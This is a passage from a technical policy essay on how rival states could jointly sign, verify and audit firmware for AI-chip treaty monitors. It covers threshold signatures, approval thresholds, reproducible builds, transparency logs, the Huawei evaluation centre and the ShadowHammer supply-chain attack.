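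Updates expire so that everyone has to install new rules and bug fixes. Otherwise a state could delay installing a stricter version until its rivals had installed it and, for a while, be the only one not bound by it. The first versions might last only a month so that the approvers could replace faulty ones quickly.

The extension rule stops a failed negotiation from locking every device, but it creates a gap described in the appendix. After all the approvers sign a stricter update, some of them could secretly extend the old one for their own data centres, where the devices could not detect that a newer version exists. Requiring a majority for extensions makes this harder, but with only three approvers, two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Attestation would reveal the old version, unless a state claimed that the chips had been lost in transit. The approvers could also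 keep their signing keys in tamper-proof devices that number everything they sign, but the appendix leaves the details to future research.

An expired device could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" that still allows small computations. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could patch a flaw in this fallback without the users' cooperation. Another variant leaves updates voluntary, so users install only those that give them more freedom. This removes their reason to fear future rules, but nobody can make them install a security fix.

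Most of these complications apply to chips that enforce rules. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient for a device that only reports, because its attestation shows which version it runs. The monitoring device in the earlier example only reports, so a treaty that relies on such monitors can adopt joint signatures without expiry dates.

### Separate signatures or one joint signature

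In the FlexHEG pseudocode, each approver has its own key and the chip counts the signatures. The alternative is a threshold signature, where the approvers hold shares of a single secret key and any k of them can jointly produce one signature. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks for designs whose output can replace an ordinary signature. Such a scheme would work even on a chip that has room for only one owner key.

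For example, suppose the secret key is 7 and any two of three approvers should be able to use it. Someone picks a line that equals 7 at zero, such as f(t) = 7 + 3t, and gives the approvers the shares f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. Two points determine a line, so the first two approvers can calculate 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. Real schemes use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share alone reveals nothing about the key.

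The approvers never need to reassemble the key. In one common family of schemes, the main part of a signature is

z = r + c·x,

where x is the secret key, r is a fresh random number and c is a hash that depends on the message. The key is a weighted sum of the shares, x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂. Each approver can therefore calculate zᵢ = rᵢ + c·λᵢ·xᵢ privately, and adding the results gives z.

Separate keys are easier to create than a threshold key. Each approver generates its own key on equipment it trusts and hands over only the public half. The simplest way to create a threshold key is to have a dealer generate it and distribute the shares. The dealer knows the whole key, at least briefly, and rival states are unlikely to agree on a dealer. Other protocols create the shares without anyone ever holding the whole key, but each approver then has to trust its own copy of some complicated software.

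With separate signatures, everyone can also see who approved an update that turns out to be malicious. An ordinary threshold signature doesn't reveal this, because it looks the same whichever approvers took part. Showing that an approver did not sign something is harder, and Petrie and Aarne think it would require evidence from every device that holds the approver's key.

Threshold signatures make it easier to change the group of approvers, because the approvers can redistribute the key shares without modifying the devices. They also save space, but this hardly matters for firmware. Even five separate signatures from ML-DSA-87, a post-quantum scheme with fairly large signatures, total only about 23 kilobytes.

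The post-quantum schemes settle the choice for now. Stern (2026) lists US standards for national security systems that call for signing firmware with LMS or XMSS, which rely only on hash functions. In both schemes, the secret key is a large set of one-time keys, and using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures. Brandão and Peralta do not expect anyone to find an efficient general threshold version of these schemes. *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (2026) describes a method that works with both but needs a trusted dealer.

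ML-DSA is more promising, but a signer has to discard attempts that would leak information about the key, so producing a signature takes about four or five tries on average. In a threshold version, the approvers would have to make these attempts together. NIST (2026) lists three candidate designs for threshold ML-DSA, called Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. All three were at the preview stage in October 2026, and NIST had not yet confirmed a deadline for full submissions.

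A treaty device designed in the next few years should therefore use separate signatures. The approvers could use LMS now if they keep careful count of the one-time keys. A safer option may come from NIST's *Call for comments* (2026), which presents draft settings for SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme that doesn't need such a count. These settings make signatures smaller and faster to check but limit each key to about 16.8 million signatures, far more than any approver would need.

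### Preparing for a broken algorithm

Joint signing offers little protection if all five approvers use the same signature algorithm and somebody breaks it, because an attacker who can forge one approver's signature can probably forge the others.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 make this a practical concern. The companies reported them to the US government and are withholding their methods. If the United States and China jointly approved updates, the US government would know about weaknesses that China might be unable to identify, possibly in the algorithm that protects China's own signature. The companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change.

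New attacks can weaken post-quantum schemes too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet in production use. That November, the company published a quantum algorithm for problems related to those ML-DSA relies on. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) explains that the speed-up appears only at sizes far larger than any the standards use, and advises users to change nothing yet but to prepare for a new key size or algorithm.

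A group of cryptographers reached a similar view in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They expect improvements to the attack but do not know whether these will reduce the computation needed to break ML-DSA. They recommend systems whose algorithms can be replaced quickly, and encourage combining schemes based on different mathematics.

Treaty hardware's signature algorithm is hard to replace quickly if the signature check is in ROM, where it protects best against the vendor. Designers should therefore put two algorithms in ROM, such as ML-DSA and a hash-based scheme, and have the device count an approver's signature only if both versions are valid. If one algorithm fails, the other still prevents forgeries, and the device doesn't need an urgent change. The parties would have more ROM code to review, and each approver would have two keys to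 manage.

If the signature check is in updatable firmware instead, the approvers can replace the signature algorithm, but they have to sign that update with the old one. They must finish the replacement before anyone can forge the old signatures, because after that a device can't distinguish a genuine replacement from a false one.

### How many of five approvers should sign

Requiring more signatures makes it harder to pass a malicious update but easier to block a necessary one. Suppose there are five approvers, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised, meaning that it would sign a malicious update because of a stolen key, a bribe or an order. Each also has a 90% chance of signing an urgent fix in time. If the approvers are independent and the device needs k signatures, an update passes with probability

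P = Σ C(5, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)⁵⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 5,

where p is 0.05 for the malicious update and 0.9 for the fix. C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j approvers from five.

Assuming independence is optimistic, since three of the approvers might be allies. In the third column of the table, these three are always compromised together, again with a 5% chance, while the other two remain independent. The last row covers a treaty between two rivals, only one of which belongs to the alliance.

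| Signatures required | Malicious update passes, all independent | Malicious update passes, three allies act together | Urgent fix passes in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver acting alone | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0012 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00003 | 0.005 | 0.92 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.0001 | 0.59 |
| Both rivals and any one other | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.81 |

If approvers act independently, a 3 of 5 rule is about 40 times less likely to let a malicious update through than a single signer, and it is also more likely to deliver a fix. That protection disappears if the three allies act together, because they can supply every signature the device needs. Once they have decided to collude, a malicious update is certain to pass under 3 of 5, but passes with probability 0.0975 under 4 of 5 and 0.0025 under 5 of 5.

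The tiny figure for 5 of 5 is also unreliable, because all five approvers may review the same code with similar tools and miss the same well-hidden flaw. If the chance that every approver would miss a flaw is 0.001, the risk is at least 0.001 no matter how many signatures the device requires.

Rival states will probably each insist on a veto, so the last row is the most realistic compromise. However, if each rival has only a 90% chance of signing in time, the fix has at most an 81% chance of passing in time. The better remedy is to make the approvers more reliable, for example by keeping staff on call and agreeing on review deadlines. This could help more than lowering the threshold, without making a malicious update easier to pass. If each approver had a 98% chance of signing in time, even a 5-of-5 rule would deliver the fix in time 90% of the time.

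### A signing procedure

For a monitoring device with these five approvers, an ordinary update could go through the following steps:

1. The developer, which may be the original vendor, sends every approver the source code, the finished firmware and an explanation of each change.
2. Each approver rebuilds the firmware from source, confirms that the hash matches and reviews the code within six weeks. Any objection has to be in writing and identify the code it concerns.
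3. Each approver signs on a computer with no network connection. The signature covers the firmware's hash, its version number and the type of device, but no individual serial numbers. The device rejects any update that names particular machines.
4. The approvers exchange signatures, and each checks the complete set before anyone installs the update.
5. The host installs the firmware on a few devices in front of inspectors from both sides, then on the rest. The anti-rollback counter moves only after the trial.

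An emergency patch needs faster approval, but an attacker will use whichever approval process is easiest. If the device accepts emergency patches with three signatures, requiring five for everything else adds no protection. Emergency patches should require signatures from both rivals and one other approver, and should expire after 14 days unless the remaining approvers sign them. An emergency patch's measurement should identify it as an emergency version, so the verifier can send inspectors while it is running. If the approvers can't agree on a patch in time, the host could pause the work the device monitors.

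Lost keys are more likely than they may seem. If each approver has a 1% chance per year of losing its key, the chance that at least one of the five does so within five years is

1 − 0.99²⁵ = 22%.

Under a 5-of-5 rule without spare keys, nobody could update the devices again if one key were lost. Each approver should therefore register a backup key at assembly and store it apart from the main key.

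If an approver loses both keys, the other four could be allowed to replace them after a 30-day wait, during which the approver can cancel the change with an old key. This lets an approver that still has a key stop the other four from pushing it out, while the replacement of keys that really are lost goes ahead. If a key is stolen, the thief could cancel the replacement too. The approver should therefore use its backup key to revoke the stolen one immediately, and all the approvers should check what has been signed with the stolen key since the theft.

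### Objections to joint control

An approver could use its veto as leverage, refusing to sign a security fix until it gets something unrelated. The majority extension partly solves this, because the existing firmware keeps working and the refusal only delays the fix. But an approver may want the delay. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a state that secretly finds a flaw, uses it to escape the rules on its own chips, and then blocks the update that would fix it. A treaty could reduce this danger by treating an unexplained refusal to sign a fix as grounds for extra inspections in the state that refused.

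Hosts may object more strongly to expiry dates, because anyone who can withhold a renewal can eventually shut down their data centres. Renewals can also fail without any ill will. If three of five approvers must sign and each is 90% reliable, a single renewal succeeds 99% of the time, but the chance that at least one fails over five years of renewals every three months is about 16%. Renewals are rarely urgent, however, so approvers can sign them weeks ahead. If this makes each approver 99% reliable, the five-year risk falls to about 0.02%.

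Better scheduling doesn't help if approvers withhold renewals on purpose. Under the 3-of-5 rule, three allied approvers could lock a rival's chips by doing nothing. Letting any single approver extend the current firmware would remove that threat to a host state that is itself an approver, but it would also let that state avoid every new rule. The two sides cannot both get what they want, which is a good reason to avoid expiry on devices that only report. According to the same paper, agreements based on reporting are probably more stable anyway, because a state that catches its rival cheating can drop its own limits at once.

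The most serious technical objection is that the vendor may keep a key for lower-level code, such as boot code or microcode, and use it to replace the code that counts the signatures. As with key revocation, ROM or fixed circuitry has to enforce the signature requirement, and no other key should be able to change anything beneath that check.

Someone also has to make sure that the factory installed the right keys. The FlexHEG papers suggest extensive testing of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If a share q of devices is tested and m devices are bad, the chance of testing at least one bad device is

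1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

A random sample that has a 63% chance of including at least one of 1,000 bad devices has only a 1% chance if there are ten. Inspectors should therefore read the public keys from every device, which takes little effort, and use destructive tests only on a sample.

The AI chip will usually still run firmware that only its vendor can sign. Petrie and Aarne's preferred design puts the guarantee processor in the chip's data path, so that verification does not depend on the chip's own reports. They suggest modifying the network card to do this, which outside developers might manage without the chip designer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if designers built the guarantee processor into the AI chips instead, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in advanced AI development.

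Other proposals could start sooner but leave more power with companies. The licensing scheme in *Superintelligence Strategy* has an expiry date like FlexHEG's, but a single company grants the renewals. Baker and colleagues would have the parties create reference values together. The parties would then jointly control which firmware they accept as compliant, but not which firmware the device installs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests updating existing chips, but on NVIDIA's GPUs the update would need NVIDIA's signature. These are reasonable interim measures if the parties also have separate monitors that no vendor can update alone.

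### Precedents from arms control

Rival states have worked on jointly trusted monitoring equipment before. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, studied how to protect data from sensors that one country places in another to check treaty compliance, such as seismic sensors that detect nuclear tests. The monitoring state feared that the host would forge the data, and the host feared that the equipment would secretly transmit other information.

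In *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (1988), Simmons proposed linking several authentication channels, one from each party. Each party can read all the data and needs to trust only the part it supplied. Nobody can forge a record undetected unless all the parties collude. This is essentially the 5-of-5 rule with separate keys, applied to data instead of firmware.

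Simmons had also shown that a signature can carry a hidden message if the signer can choose some of the random numbers in it. This is still a concern with ML-DSA. It has a mode that uses no fresh randomness, but Brandão and Peralta point out that a host cannot tell from the signature whether the signer used that mode. A host that fears leaks therefore has to review the device's signing code as well as the reports the device sends.

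Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem with warheads. An instrument has to confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design, so engineers put an "information barrier" between the detector and a simple yes-or-no display. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later designed one together. The parties to an inspection can build trust in a system by making several identical copies, then choosing at random which to use and which to take apart. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University described a detector built around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. The chip is simple enough to examine, and its makers could hardly have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection decades later.

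These precedents support joint authentication and the use of very simple devices. They are much weaker evidence for joint updates, because the instruments did one fixed job and were not designed to receive new code every few months. The precedents also don't show whether rival states could agree on a security patch within weeks.

States that cannot agree on shared firmware could build duplicate equipment instead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a device with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, that follow the same specification, and the device locks if their outputs differ. The paper suggests that this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Each bloc could then sign firmware only for its own processor, without giving the other a key. But both blocs would have to agree on any update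 that changed the outputs and install it at the same time, or the device would lock. They would still need an enclosure that both trust to protect the part that compares the outputs.

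## Checking that every device runs the reviewed code

Joint signing settles who may approve an update, but the approvers also need to know that the file they signed comes from the source code they reviewed, and that every device runs that file. Reviewers read source code, which programmers write, and a compiler turns it into the binary code that a device runs. If someone changes the code between those two stages, by accident or on purpose, the source will not show the change.

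### What Britain learned from inspecting Huawei

Britain encountered this gap while inspecting Huawei's telecoms equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but its staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence staff, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products mattered. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), about 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies.

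The centre's staff had Huawei's source code but could not show that British networks were running it. They tried to rebuild products from source and get a result equivalent to Huawei's official release. Huawei supplied four products for this test. The first, a broadband product, had a repeatable build, but British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software they did not have. The centre had not finished checking the other three by the end of the year.

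The board blamed Huawei's build process. The machines that compiled the code contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the tools could produce different output from the same source. Components that appeared to have the same version number differed significantly. The centre could not easily recreate many of Huawei's build environments, so it could not tell whether a mismatch had an innocent cause.

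The board concluded that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering rather than to Chinese state interference. Huawei (2019) overstated the findings when it responded that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors. A clean review of the source code could not rule out a backdoor in binaries that nobody had matched to that code.

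The situation improved somewhat in 2020, when Huawei provided eight product builds that the centre could easily link to their source, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Huawei promised to do the same for all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. British officials had first demanded proper control of versions and build tools ten years earlier. US sanctions on Huawei disrupted the centre's work until Huawei moved the centre into a separate company. A treaty's review centre would need an exemption from the parties' sanctions before it opened.

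The parties should therefore accept only firmware that someone outside the vendor has rebuilt. This is much easier for a new, small monitoring device than for a telecoms company's existing products.

### Building the same file twice

A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and settings always produce the same file, bit for bit. Two rival states can then compile the firmware separately and check that

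H(state A's build) = H(state B's build) = H(vendor's build).

If the hashes match, neither state has to trust the vendor's build machines. When they don't match, the cause is usually mundane. *They don't care about this* (2026) gives the examples of compilers copying the date or the developer's folder names into the finished file. Developers can remove such differences or explain and document them, which *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) calls an "accountable build". The British centre accepted explained differences in 2020. A treaty should require identical files where possible, because a person has to judge every explained difference and a vendor could hide a change among them.

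Matching hashes can still mislead if both states use the same compromised tool. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) demonstrates this with strip, a small program that runs after the compiler. An altered version of strip inserted the same malicious code into every rebuild, so the hashes matched. One established test rebuilds a compiler with an independent one and compares the results, but it does not examine tools that run later. Each state should build its own tools from source, starting from as few ready-made programs as possible. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes this approach as "bootstrappable builds".

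Closed firmware is harder to check because the vendor would have to let both states rebuild the code, perhaps in a guarded centre like HCSEC, and would need permission from every company whose code it licenses. *Kettle* (2026) points out that one component that does not build reproducibly breaks the guarantee for the whole product. It proposes attested builds as an alternative, but a verifier that distrusts the vendor of the attesting hardware would gain little from them. The reviewers also cannot reproduce the vendor's signature, so they have to compare the firmware without it.

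Someone also has to rebuild the code. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that very few independent parties do this, even for popular software with reproducible builds. Rival states would have a much stronger motive to do it than most software users.

### Logging every release

A successful rebuild shows that one file matches its source, but the vendor may have signed other files that reviewers never saw. A transparency log deals with this by recording every release in a public list. The log's operator can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones without leaving evidence.

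The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. The operator signs the root. For four releases with hashes a, b, c and d,

root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)).

An inclusion proof shows that a release is in the log without sending the whole log. For release c, the proof consists of d and H(a ‖ b). The device hashes c and d together, hashes the result with H(a ‖ b), and checks that the output matches the signed root. For a log with a million releases, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. A similar proof shows that a new root still includes everything under an old one.

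A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show one to the reviewers and the other to a chosen device. *STH Witness* calls this a split-view attack. The remedy is independent witnesses, who sign a root only if it extends the last one they saw. In a treaty, each state could run a witness, and the device could require signatures from both. A device without a network connection can still check the proof and the signatures, because the update can carry them. The software library *boot-transparency* lets a bootloader make these checks offline.

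ArmoredWitness, an open-source device that acts as a witness for other logs, already rejects unlogged firmware. *Can I get a witness network*, from transparency.dev, presents it as something custodians around the world can install. According to ArmoredWitness' *Transparency*, each entry in the device's firmware log gives the exact version of the source code, the compiler version, the settings and the hash of the finished firmware. The project publishes a program that rebuilds the firmware for every new entry and reports whether the hashes match.

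Before the device installs an update, it checks the firmware's hash, the inclusion proof and the operator's signature on the root. It checks the stored proofs again every time it starts. The updater cannot replace the bootloader, and starting the recovery firmware requires flipping a switch on the device. Custodians can also copy the firmware onto another computer and compare it with the public log.

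The checks that ArmoredWitness lists for the device itself do not include signatures from outside witnesses, so the project could in principle sign a false log for one device. A custodian who compared that device with the public log should notice. A treaty device should require the witnesses' signatures before it installs anything.

### What a log can and cannot reveal

Google now logs its production Android apps released after 1 May 2026. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* describes a signature as a "certificate of origin" and a log entry as a "certificate of intent". Someone who steals the signing key can produce a valid signature, but the file's absence from the log would show that Google had not meant to release it. davek argues in *Binaries Under Doormats* that full logging makes it infeasible to distribute an update covertly, even under a secret court order. This helps treaty partners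 because, even if a government ordered a vendor to log the update, the other side would have a copy to examine.

A log does not stop a vendor from openly publishing a harmful update. As transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* puts it, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." Each state therefore has to download and examine every entry, because a search might leave some out. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes AI servers that receive data from a customer's phone only if their software's measurements are in a public log, but Apple may publish the software up to 90 days after logging it. A treaty should require vendors to give states the software, and time to review it, before any device accepts the update.

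### An update aimed at 600 machines

A harmful update can also reach every machine but act on only a few. Between June and November 2018, attackers distributed altered copies of ASUS Live Update, a program that installs new firmware and drivers on ASUS computers. The copies had valid ASUS signatures and came from the company's official servers, according to Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019). More than 57,000 Kaspersky customers installed them. Kaspersky thought the worldwide total might exceed a million, while CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) put it at around 500,000.

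The malware compared each computer's network hardware address with a built-in list of targets and downloaded further code only if it found a match. Kaspersky recovered more than 600 target addresses from over 200 samples. On every other computer, the malware showed almost no activity.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed it. If a million machines had the update and 600 were targets, a laboratory watching 100 random machines would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one target. A few users noticed suspicious update messages. One posted a picture on Reddit in June 2018, and when another asked about a similar message that September, ASUS advised a virus scan. Kaspersky discovered the attack in January 2019.

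Comparing files would have worked better than watching the machines' behavior. Every affected computer held an altered file, whether or not it was a target, so comparing that file with a log or a clean rebuild could have exposed the attack on any of them. To pass the log check, the attackers would also have needed to get their file into the log. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* explains that Google keeps logging separate from signing for its Pixel phones, so that a stolen signing key alone is not enough.

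This advantage disappears if the vendor sends the altered file only to its targets. Inspectors can then find the file only by examining a targeted device.

### How many devices to check

The formula for testing finished devices at the factory, 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ, also gives the chance that random checks find at least one device running altered firmware. Here q is the share of devices that inspectors check, and m is the number running altered firmware. If 50 of 10,000 devices are altered, about 600 checks give a 95% chance of finding one, because 1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. If only one device is altered, the same 600 checks have a 6% chance of finding it.

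| Altered devices out of 10,000 | Chance of finding one with 600 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 9,500 |
| 5 | 27% | about 4,500 |
| 10 | 46% | about 2,600 |
| 50 | 95% | about 580 |
| 100 | 99.8% | about 290 |

The number of devices a cheat has to alter depends on its goal. Suppose each monitor covers one server with eight GPUs, and the host wants to hide a training run on 10,000 GPUs. It has to alter 1,250 monitors, which is one in eight of the total, so 23 random checks give inspectors a 95% chance of finding an altered one. But a vendor that wants to steal a model may need to alter only one device. If all the monitors send their counts to a single computer that adds them up, a host may need to alter only that computer. Inspectors should therefore check every such computer at each visit and sample the individual monitors.

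Repeated sampling helps against an alteration that stays in place. If inspectors check a new random sample of 600 devices every month, their chance of finding a single altered device rises to 52% after a year and 95% after about four years.

These figures assume that a check never misses altered firmware and that the host cannot restore the approved version before a device is checked. Inspectors should arrive and block the site's update routes before they choose which devices to check.

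### Evidence from outside the device

A device's report of its own firmware can be false if an update can change the code that measures that firmware. According to LVFS, a service that distributes firmware for Linux computers, some devices let another computer read their firmware back, while others only return a checksum they calculated themselves. Such a checksum is no more reliable than the device's own report. LVFS also says that ordinary software cannot reliably read the flash chip that holds a computer's UEFI firmware.

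**Reading the flash memory with separate equipment** avoids this problem. Inspectors connect their own reader to the chip and compare its contents with the approved file. This works even if the firmware is encrypted, as long as the inspectors have an approved copy in the same encrypted form. The parties need to agree beforehand which parts of the memory may differ between devices, such as settings and serial numbers, and check that no code can hide there. The reader cannot find code that exists only in working memory. It also cannot reach flash memory sealed inside another chip, so designers of new monitors should put the flash where inspectors can reach it.

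**Recording every update that enters the site** provides evidence for the periods between inspectors' visits. All firmware could pass through one computer that both sides have examined. The computer would keep a copy of each file and check its hash against the log. Inspectors should not treat the sender's address as proof that a file is safe, since the malicious ShadowHammer files came from ASUS's real servers. The computer will miss a file that someone carries in on a disk, so the parties still need to seal or watch any other route for loading firmware.

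**Comparing devices from different suppliers** makes a false report harder to arrange. Each side could supply a monitor to count the same traffic, and a large difference between the counts would trigger an inspection. But if accurate monitors sometimes disagree by 2%, a compromised one could undercount by nearly that much without triggering an inspection. The suppliers must also be independent in practice and not license the same firmware from a third company.

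Apple uses servers in Google's data centres that contain Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation of the parts that could leak a customer's data depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. The suppliers it names are all American, so China would need at least one root of trust from another country.

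Network taps and power sensors can check a GPU's activity without relying on its firmware. Baker and colleagues propose checking the tapped traffic for anything that conflicts with the host's declared work. A separate group of guarded chips would repeat parts of that work to see whether the results match.

Suppose a server uses 12 kilowatts when training and 4 when idle. If 1,000 servers report that they are idle while they are training, the site's electricity use will be 8 megawatts higher than expected. The host could explain the extra power by declaring some other work, so the guarded chips need to repeat some of that work. The verifier could own the taps and sensors, but the host would have to inspect them for leaks and would want a say in any update to them.

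Baker and colleagues warn that much of this technology still has to be built or tested, and that hosts could probably get around it until that is done. They also count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence gathering as separate forms of verification. These are available sooner and could expose a secret update through the people who wrote, signed or installed it.

### What to do when a check fails

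The parties should agree on a response before any device fails a check, because each side will otherwise argue for the procedure that suits it.

Inspectors should first preserve the evidence. Nobody should restart the device, since that can erase a microcode patch or other code held only in memory. Inspectors should block the device's update routes, copy whatever memory they can reach while it is running, and then read the flash. Each side should keep a copy and sign its hash, so that neither can alter the evidence later. Inspectors should also save the log entries and recorded update files.

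The vendor's files can't replace this evidence. Three days after Kaspersky discovered the ShadowHammer attack, ASUS gave Kaspersky an archive of its update tools going back to the start of 2018, and none of them were infected. Kaspersky had the infected versions only because it had collected them elsewhere.

The verifier should then stop relying on the device. If inspectors last read its flash 90 days ago, they should treat all 90 days of its reports as unconfirmed and use the taps, power records and other monitors for that period instead. They should also check other devices that received the same update. If the remaining evidence is too weak to show compliance, the host should pause the work the device was monitoring until a replacement is in place.

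Treaty firmware should have its own signing keys, so that revoking one does not disable anything else. The ShadowHammer attackers used two certificates that ASUS had also used to sign at least 3,000 legitimate files. This made them hard to revoke, and ASUS was still signing new software with one of them a month after Kaspersky's warning.

Only then should the parties try to decide whether they have found a bug or an attack.

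| Question | More like a bug | More like an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Which devices have the code? | Every device of that model | A few, with no technical reason for the difference |
| Is the file in the log? | Yes, and it matches the source | No, although its signature is valid |
| What triggers the fault? | A general condition, such as a very large number | A list of particular devices |
| Whom does the error help? | Neither side consistently | The same side each time |

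The Huawei centre's findings mostly fit the middle column, while ShadowHammer's target list belongs in the last column. Reproducible builds make the answers clearer. A mismatch between source and binary meant little with Huawei's build process, because innocent mismatches were common. If a device's builds normally match exactly, a mismatch calls for an urgent investigation.

Some cases will stay unresolved because a vendor can disguise a planted flaw as a mistake. The treaty should therefore let inspectors take a device out of service without proof of intent. Whether the flaw was planted or accidental, the device should stay out of use until both sides have reviewed the fix and confirmed that the device is running it.

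Accusing another state requires stronger evidence. A target list shows that someone planned an attack, but a valid signature does not identify the attacker. Every altered copy of ASUS's update program had the company's signature, and Kaspersky thinks the attackers either copied ASUS's certificates or misused a computer that held them. Inspectors who find a vendor's signature on malicious code should examine the vendor's signing records before blaming the company or its government.
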